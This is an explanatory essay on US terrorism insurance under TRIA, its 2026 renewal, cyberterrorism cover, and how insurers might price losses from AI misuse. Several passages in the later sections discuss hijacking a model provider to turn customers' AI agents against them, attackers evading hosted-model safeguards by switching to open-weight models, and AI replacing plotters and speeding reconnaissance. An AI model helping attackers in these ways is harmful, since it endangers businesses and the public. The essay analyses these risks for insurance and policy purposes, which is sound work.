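Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) in November 2002. It requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers, who are free to decline it, and it charges insurers nothing in advance for federal reinsurance. After an attack, insurers pay claims in the ordinary way and then apply to the Treasury for partial reimbursement. Webel and Naamane (2025), in *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act*, a statement to Congress from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describe the current rules:

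1. The Treasury Secretary must certify the attack as an act of terrorism. It has to be violent or dangerous to life, property or infrastructure, cause damage in the United States or certain places outside it, and form part of an effort to coerce the American public or government or to influence policy. It must also cause more than $5m of insured losses.
2. The industry's losses from certified attacks must pass $200m in the year. This is the programme trigger.
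3. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines of business that TRIA covers.
4. The government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible.
5. Once the industry's losses for the year reach $100bn, neither the government nor insurers that have met their deductibles owe anything more.
6. The Treasury later recoups some or all of its payments through a surcharge on commercial policies.

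An insurer with $1bn of relevant premiums and a $700m loss from a certified attack has a deductible of $200m. The government pays 80% of the remaining $500m, which is $400m, and the insurer bears $300m in total.

For a loss of this size, TRIA works like an expensive loan to the whole industry. If no other insurer had a loss, the Treasury would then have to recover 140% of its $400m, or $560m, from commercial policyholders across the country, most of them unaffected by the attack.

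For larger attacks, the backstop includes a real subsidy, because the Treasury must recoup its payments only until the industry as a whole has borne a set amount, about $53.3bn in 2025. Suppose an attack costs $90bn and the affected insurers' deductibles absorb $30bn. Insurers also pay 20% of the remaining $60bn, which brings their total to $42bn, and the government pays the other $48bn. The Treasury must recover 140% of the $11.3bn gap between $42bn and $53.3bn, or about $15.8bn. That leaves taxpayers with about $32bn unless the Treasury chooses to levy more, and the law limits that extra surcharge to 3% of premiums a year.

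TRIA makes it less costly for an insurer to misjudge the frequency of attacks, though it doesn't help the insurer estimate that frequency. Suppose the insurer with $1bn of premiums faces one possible loss, of $10bn. Without the backstop, its average annual loss is $200m if such attacks come once in 50 years and $20m if they come once in 500. With the backstop, the insurer bears $2.16bn of the $10bn, and the two averages fall to about $43m and $4m. The first is still ten times the second, but the gap between them shrinks from $180m to about $39m.

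The $200m trigger can leave smaller insurers without government help even when their losses exceed their deductibles. An insurer with $100m of premiums has a deductible of $20m, but if it alone suffers a $150m loss, the industry total is below the trigger and the government pays nothing. The trigger hardly matters for the 60 or so largest insurers, because their deductibles exceed $200m.

Policyholders also face gaps in cover for the most destructive attacks. Most American commercial policies exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological damage, whatever its cause, and TRIA reimburses insurers only for claims that their policies cover. Pool Re covers such attacks up to the full sum insured. Even where American insurers can't exclude them, as in workers' compensation, the $100bn cap would limit payouts. The cap is less than a quarter of the $447bn that the Academy estimated in 2006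 for a medium-sized attack of this kind on New York. Congress has never raised the cap, which would be nearly $180bn today if it had kept pace with inflation.

No Treasury Secretary has ever certified an attack, not even the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, so the rules above have never been used and the federal government has paid nothing under them.

### The argument over subsidy

Supporters of TRIA point to that zero and to the market for terrorism cover. The typical price has fallen from more than 7% of a business's property premium in 2003 to around 3%, and between 60% and 80% of businesses buy cover, depending on the measure. When TRIA lapsed for twelve days at the turn of 2015, terrorism exclusions that insurers had written in advance took effect. Naamane concluded that without some form of loss sharing, insurers would probably limit cover or leave certain markets.

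The low cost is weaker evidence than the lapse, because a reinsurer that charged far too little would also appear to cost nothing until its first claim. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the House's renewal bill would reduce the federal deficit by more than $1bn. The 140% recoupment makes a saving possible, but the estimate also depends on how often large attacks occur.

Critics object that insurers collect premiums for a risk that the public partly carries. Webel cites a Treasury estimate that insurers took in $68.3bn for terrorism cover from 2003 to 2023, with no significant claims. Steve Ellis of Taxpayers for Common Sense, quoted by Legis1, a news service covering Congress, argued that a private market would grow if the government stopped giving reinsurance away. In 2002, Congress also described TRIA as a temporary measure to let insurers build up capital and learn to price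 the risk.

American property and casualty insurers had a surplus of $1.08tn at the end of 2024, about twice the inflation-adjusted figure for the start of 2002, although that money backs all their policies. Pricing made less progress. Webel told Congress that the industry's tools for terrorism hadn't developed as well as hoped. Insurers are no longer short of capital but still have trouble estimating how often attacks will happen, which weakens the case for expecting them to take over from the government once they have enough money.

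Congress could still shift more of the cost to the industry. Under the 2014 rules, the industry had to bear $27.5bn before taxpayers bore any net cost. Naamane reported a GAO calculation that, for a $50bn attack, raising that amount to $35bn would have cut the net federal cost from $23bn to $15bn. To save as much through the deductible, Congress would have had to raise it from 20% of premiums to more than 35%.

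Another criticism is that cheap insurance weakens prevention, because people take more risk when somebody else will bear the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. Darius Lakdawalla and George Zanjani argued in *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism* (2005) that some precautions only displace attacks, so property owners may buy more protection than is best for society, and subsidised insurance can discourage the excess. They also argued that visible caution may damage national prestige if it looks like giving in.

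Two identical office towers illustrate their point about displacement. Suppose terrorists cause an average of $10m of damage a year, split evenly between the towers. If one owner hires guards for $2m a year, every attack moves to the other tower, which saves the first owner $5m a year in damage. The second owner then has a strong reason to hire guards too. Once both have guards, the attacks divide evenly again, and the owners together spend $4m a year without reducing the total damage. If both had cheap insurance whose price didn't depend on guards, neither would gain by hiring them.

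The reply applies only to precautions that move attacks elsewhere. Shatter-resistant glass reduces injuries wherever a bomb goes off, and cheap insurance also gives owners less reason to install it. The effect on either kind of precaution is probably small. A business that pays $1m a year for property insurance might pay $30,000 of that for terrorism coverage, and even a generous discount on $30,000 wouldn't pay for many guards. The criticism would be stronger if coverage without federal help would cost many times more.

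### The 2026 renewal

TRIA expires on 31 December 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 on 29 June 2026 to extend it through 2034, as Hemenway (2026) reported in *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*. Insurers and developers wanted an early decision because many policies and building projects already run past 2027.

The House bill mostly keeps the existing division of losses. Committee members had voted 49 to 2 against an amendment to cut the federal share to 70%, raise the trigger to $250m and study an annual fee for insurers, according to Hermann's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, an article for an actuaries' magazine. The bill's main changes concern certification. From 2029 an attack would have to cause more than $10m of insured losses to be certified. The bill sets no deadline for starting a review, but the Treasury would have to announce a review within 30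 days of starting it and decide within another 90. It could extend the review to a year after the damage. If it made no decision in time, it could no longer certify the attack.

The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 by unanimous consent on 28 September. The two bills differed, so Congress would have to reconcile them or adopt one, according to Hemenway's *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2026). IA Magazine's *House Passes Terrorism Insurance Reauthorization* described an earlier proposal by the Senate bill's sponsor, Dave McCormick, as a seven-year extension without the House's changes. House leaders then scheduled the Senate bill for a vote on 8 December, under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, according to Newsroom America's *House Returns Tuesday to Vote on Postal Facility Namings* (2026). If the House passes the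 bill unchanged, it will go to the president.

### Cyberterrorism

Congress and the British government designed their schemes with bombs in mind, but both schemes now cover some attacks through computer networks. Pool Re covers cyberterrorism that causes physical damage. It would cover a fire that terrorists started by hacking a factory's controls, but not a company's loss of data alone. Pool Re's private reinsurers accept the same physical-damage risk, which the contracts call remote digital interference.

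The US Treasury clarified in 2021 that TRIA can apply to terrorism losses under eligible cyber insurance policies. The losses must still come from an attack that the Treasury Secretary certifies, and Naamane identified three obstacles to certification. Stealing data or shutting down a website may not count as violent or dangerous. Ransomware gangs may want only money, but the law requires an intent to coerce the public or the government or to influence policy. The damage may also fall outside the territory the law covers, for instance if an American company keeps its server abroad.

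Intent is even harder to establish when an attack is anonymous, because the Treasury can't easily show a political motive without knowing who was responsible. Under the House bill, if the Treasury had already opened a review and investigators took more than a year after the damage to identify the attackers, the deadline could pass before the Treasury had grounds to certify the attack. Insurers could then receive no federal support for catastrophic losses from a cyberattack, even if investigators later traced it to terrorists.

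In 2022 the GAO recommended that the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security jointly assess whether catastrophic cyberattacks need their own federal insurance scheme. It said any such scheme should clearly define which attacks it covers and include security requirements or incentives, so that companies wouldn't rely on federal help instead of protecting themselves. Both departments agreed to the assessment, but by April 2025 the Treasury hadn't told the GAO when it would finish it.

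## Pricing losses from deliberate misuse of AI

Each year the US Treasury describes a hypothetical terrorist attack and asks insurers that cover terrorism what it would cost them. One recent scenario, a car bomb that spreads radioactive material through an American city, specified the location, time, bomb size and wind direction. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. The Treasury didn't ask how likely the attack was, so the exercise covers only severity, which terrorism models handle best.

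Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose extending the exercise to catastrophes from advanced AI and adding the missing probabilities. (This is Carson Ezell, not the Ezell who defended expert probabilities against Brown and Cox.) They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. Their procedure runs in rounds:

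1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or a government body, writes a detailed story of one catastrophe.
2. Underwriters who had no part in writing the story estimate its probability and its cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the observed and imagined catastrophes into a running estimate of the expected loss.
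5. It publishes the story and the estimates, then starts again with a new story.

Suppose attacks of known kinds cost an average of $200m a year, and one round of the exercise produces an imagined attack with a yearly chance of 1% and a loss of $20bn. The imagined attack adds another $200m to the expected annual loss, so an analyst who used only the historical record would estimate half the total. The total still leaves out catastrophes that nobody has imagined, and Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who have been through the exercise may underestimate those.

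Separating the writers from the underwriters makes it easier to give a vivid but implausible story a very low probability, though it doesn't make the probabilities accurate. The procedure's mathematical model assumes that each type of catastrophe occurs at a constant rate, which is doubtful when attackers adapt. Publishing the results would also show attackers the defenders' analysis, which is how the ranking in Brown and Cox's example became inaccurate.

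In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) focus more on what happened to insurance after 9/11. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, and many of the others work for insurers and brokers. Trout and colleagues estimate that the attacks cost about $150bn in 2026 dollars, of which deaths and destroyed property account for only $56bn. They attribute most of the rest to frightened consumers, and say insurers' sudden withdrawal made it worse.

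Their "lesson of 9/11" is that insurers that carry a risk without pricing it will withdraw after the first catastrophe. They report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (AI systems that act with little supervision) was in policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. They suggest that the Treasury use an AI-enabled attack in its yearly exercise.

Trout and colleagues also call terrorism "not a perfect analogy", mainly for economic reasons. So much of the American stock market depends on AI companies that an AI catastrophe could reduce the value of insurers' investments just as claims arrived. The analogy also depends on five premises about the attacks: that modellers can estimate severity, that attackers lack skill and people, that reconnaissance takes considerable resources, that defenders can control frequency, and that attack rates stay roughly constant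 during a policy.

### Losses without a blast radius

When AI helps someone plan a physical attack, modellers can still use their existing estimates of the harm. A bomb still damages what is near it, and AI mainly changes how likely the attack is and how large a weapon the attacker can make.

A cyberattack can reach companies anywhere that use the same vulnerable software, so an insurer can't control its exposure by limiting how many policies it sells in one district. An accident in 2024 gave some idea of the possible scale. Trout and colleagues estimate that a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike caused tens of billions of dollars in American losses.

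AI adds more of these shared dependencies. Three companies supply the models behind over 80% of business deployments. An attacker who learned to hijack one company's model could perhaps turn many customers' AI agents against them at once, though researchers have so far demonstrated such attacks only on a small scale. Cyber insurers already model failures at the large cloud companies. But according to Trout and colleagues, nobody systematically tracks how many AI agents rely on each model provider, so insurers can't map these shared dependencies as they can map which insured towers stand close together.

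Even the present cost of cybercrime is uncertain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites an estimate of about $500bn a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100bn to $1tn. That figure includes what companies spend on defence, which insurers wouldn't pay.

### Smaller plots and cheaper reconnaissance

Woo's figures for how often the authorities stop plots imply that a plot involving ten people escapes notice about 5% of the time, and one involving two people about 55% of the time. If AI could do the work of eight of the ten plotters, the plot would get past the authorities about eleven times as often. The frequency of successful attacks that an insurer expects would rise by the same factor if the smaller plot worked as well and terrorists attempted it as often.

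That calculation omits the chance that an AI provider will detect the plot. Plotters who use a commercial AI service reveal some of their plans to the company that runs it. In November 2025 Anthropic reportedly caught Chinese state-backed hackers using its model, Claude, against dozens of targets. The AI had carried out 80–90% of the tactical work without human intervention, so the case is evidence both that AI can replace accomplices and that a provider can detect misuse. Attackers who run a model on their own computers avoid this kind of monitoring.

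The clearest evidence that AI can supply missing skills comes from cyberattacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes skilled labour as the main constraint on the number of attacks, and says AI is removing that constraint. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND in which access to a language model made little difference to teams planning a biological attack. The exercise used much weaker models than today's, so its result is poor evidence about current risk.

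AI may also make reconnaissance easier. In Brown and Cox's example, an attacker who could investigate two plans before choosing raised his chance of success from 60% to 72%. Someone with ten independent options, each with a 30% chance of working, would succeed 30% of the time by picking one at random and 97% of the time by first finding out which would work. A terrorist risks arrest at each building he scouts, but a hacker in another country can have software test thousands of networks.

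Defenders can search for weaknesses too. With the help of Mythos, Mozilla released 423 security fixes for its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025. Each fix stops attackers from exploiting a weakness they might have found, as long as people install it in time.

### Safeguards and the length of a policy

Losses from AI misuse would depend partly on what AI developers do to prevent it, just as terrorism losses depend on counterterrorism. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards for every user on the same day, whereas police can't protect every target that quickly. The developer can't do this for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. Because users of a hosted model share the same safeguards, a trick that defeats them may work for every attacker until the developer responds.

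Suppose 60% of attackers use hosted models and a new safeguard stops 90% of those attackers. Attacks fall by 54% if everyone it stops gives up, but by only 27% if half of them switch to open-weight models that work equally well. Such switching is another example of displacement, and an insurer that counted only the blocked attempts would cut its prices too far.

Terrorism modellers have typically revised their estimates of attack frequency every few years. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months, an eightfold increase over a one-year policy. Nobody knows how this translates into attacks. If the attack rate grew that fast, the average rate over the year would be about 3.4 times the rate on the first day, and an insurer that priced the policy on the first day's rate would collect premiums covering less than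 a third of its expected losses.

### Estimates from experts

Insurers can't determine the frequency of AI-assisted attacks from public records. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no public source with complete figures even for attacks on large financial companies. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, one anonymous participant said that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than $20bn a year. That estimate is one person's opinion, and it includes damage that criminals would have done without AI.

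In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate AI's effect on cyber risk. The lead author and several colleagues worked at SaferAI, an AI risk organisation. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading cyber power. For each, they estimated the expected yearly loss worldwide by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage from a successful attack.

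They first estimated these factors for a world without useful AI, using past incidents and reviews by specialists. Then they asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular problems from two cybersecurity tests. Because the estimates are tied to test scores, insurers could revise a price when a new model comes out instead of waiting for claims.

Nine of the 43 invited specialists took part in two rounds of estimates, with a discussion in between. They considered one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, which required about 50 estimates from each person. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five invented experts.

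With the best AI of October 2025, the expected loss was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and phishing showed the largest relative increase. No single factor explained the increases across the scenarios. The four factors are multiplied together, so if AI raised each by 20%, the expected loss would roughly double.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated loss fell. The simulated experts thought that current AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the very high values that had raised the baseline's average. The fall may therefore be due more to the estimation method than to AI's effect on attackers.

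The one scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed gives another reason for caution. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When each group's estimates were multiplied together, the results for how much AI increased the total loss could differ more than tenfold between the groups. The human estimates also had problems. For example, one specialist apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure for the world with AI that was a third of it.

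Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their study estimates average losses from familiar crimes and doesn't model extreme cases separately, so an insurer worried about catastrophes would need other estimates. The study also assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't respond, and both assumptions raise the estimates.

### From a range of rates to a price

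Suppose, for illustration, that an AI-assisted attack could cause a $10bn insured loss, and experts put its yearly chance somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50. The pure premium, which is the expected loss before expenses and profit, then lies between $10m and $200m. A premium of $50m could be five times the expected loss or a quarter of it. Ten years without an attack would hardly help show which rate is right, since the chance of that is 99% at the low rate and 82% at the high one.

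Insurers can limit the damage from a bad estimate by capping what each policy pays. If an insurer sells 100 policies that each pay at most $20m, the attack can't cost it more than $2bn, and the range for the pure premium shrinks to between $2m and $40m. The top of that range is still twenty times the bottom, but the largest possible error is now $38m a year instead of $190m. Trout and colleagues report that limits for AI cover are currently in the tens of millions of dollars. Shorter policy periods would also help, because insurers could change the price sooner.

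An insurer could also charge extra because it doesn't know the rate. If it thought both ends of the original range equally likely, it would expect to lose $105m, and a cautious insurer might charge closer to $200m. Companies with good defences might then refuse to buy, leaving the insurer with the customers most likely to claim.

Some insurers exclude AI instead. Verisk has published standard wording that removes claims arising from generative AI from general liability policies. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers treat AI risk differently depending on the peril. Some explicitly cover errors by AI models, and the cyber insurer Coalition advertises cover for deepfakes. Older policies often leave it unclear whether they cover losses from a crime in which AI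 was only the criminal's tool. The comparison relies on what insurers state publicly, which may differ from what they would pay.

Leung and colleagues also say that intentional acts are hard to insure. Insurers could still cover misuse, because a stranger's crime is accidental from the victim's point of view. It is harder for AI misuse to meet the requirements that insurers can estimate its probability and that one event won't hit many policyholders at once. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues were still urging modelling firms such as Verisk and Moody's to start building AI catastrophe scenarios with loss estimates.

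For larger losses, insurers could raise money by issuing catastrophe bonds, but these supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover, and investors would still need somebody to assess the risk. AI developers could also form a mutual and insure one another. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, favours requiring the leading developers to buy catastrophe cover, ideally from a specialist mutual that would also monitor their safety.

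The American nuclear industry offers a precedent. Private insurers cover about the first $500m of an accident, nuclear companies collectively cover about the next $13bn, and the government provides a backstop. Because the companies pay most of their share only after an accident, the scheme, like TRIA, depends less on an accurate estimate of frequency. But AI has far fewer leading developers than nuclear power has reactors, so each would have to bear a large part of any loss. People who misuse AI can also seek out the system with the weakest safeguards, a risk that has no equivalent in nuclear accidents.

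Trout and colleagues expect private markets to offer almost no cover for AI catastrophes above $50bn, leaving governments to cover them. They say a government could demand better security in return for a backstop. It could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of AI models, which would help them judge what attackers might soon be able to do.

### The case against a price

Even with all these arrangements, a sceptic could argue that nobody can price the risk. Assigning probabilities requires a list of events, and Carpenter and colleagues concede that nobody can list every catastrophe AI might cause. For the events on the list, estimates of AI's effect can differ tenfold, and the technology may change several times before the policy ends. Major losses are too rare to show that an estimate is bad, and meanwhile the insurer with the lowest estimate may win the most customers.

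Insurance can also encourage the crime it covers. Some scholars find that ransomware cover has made ransomware more profitable, because insured victims can afford to pay. Terrorists, by contrast, don't collect any of the insurance on a building they bomb. Trout and colleagues, who want insurers to cover much more AI risk, accept that insurers "will always struggle to control or price" criminal misuse.

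Sceptics are probably right that no one can defend a precise figure for rare catastrophes. Their objection is weaker for everyday fraud and ransomware, where insurers receive enough claims to notice when criminals change their methods, as insurers do with burglary. Refusing to set a price also doesn't remove the risk from policies that don't mention AI. Insurers may already be covering some of it without charging for it, as they did with terrorism before 2001.

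### One attack, three possible attackers

Suppose attackers use AI to find a flaw in widely used office software and shut down thousands of American companies, causing $10bn of losses but no physical damage. The attackers might be extremists who want to change government policy, a gang that wants ransoms, or a foreign state trying to coerce the United States.

| Attacker | Victims' cyber insurance | Federal terrorism backstop (TRIA) |
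|---|---|---|
| Extremists | Probably pays, up to the policy limits | Shares the loss if the Treasury certifies the attack |
| Ransom gang | Probably pays, up to the policy limits | Doesn't apply if the gang wanted only money |
| Foreign state | May not pay, because of exclusions for war or state-backed attacks | Could apply if the Treasury can establish the motive, but not in a war declared by Congress |

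The exclusions in the last row are hard to apply. Since 2023 the Lloyd's insurance market has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function, and lawyers could dispute whether this attack did. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, which the American government blamed on Russia, New Jersey courts ruled that an older war exclusion didn't release the drug company Merck's property insurers from paying. If the victims were in Britain, Pool Re wouldn't pay in any of the three cases, because nothing physical was damaged.

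The attackers' motive would matter less in a lawsuit against the AI developer. Under ordinary American negligence law, the victims would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions, which courts judge partly by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. The developer could reply that the attackers' crime was the real cause, or that the law often bars negligence claims for purely financial losses. Its defense would be stronger if the attackers had removed the safeguards from an open-weight model. Some scholars want strict liability for catastrophic harm from AI, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness.

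An insurer selling cyber policies would have to estimate who the attackers might be as well as how often they would succeed. If an attack that causes $10bn of losses has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $100m a year. Suppose policy limits don't reduce payouts and the exclusion for state-backed attacks holds. If a third of such attacks come from states, insurers should expect to pay about $67m a year, and victims bear the other $33m. If two-thirds come from states, insurers should expect to pay about $33m and victims bear $67m, even though the attacks are no more frequent or damaging.
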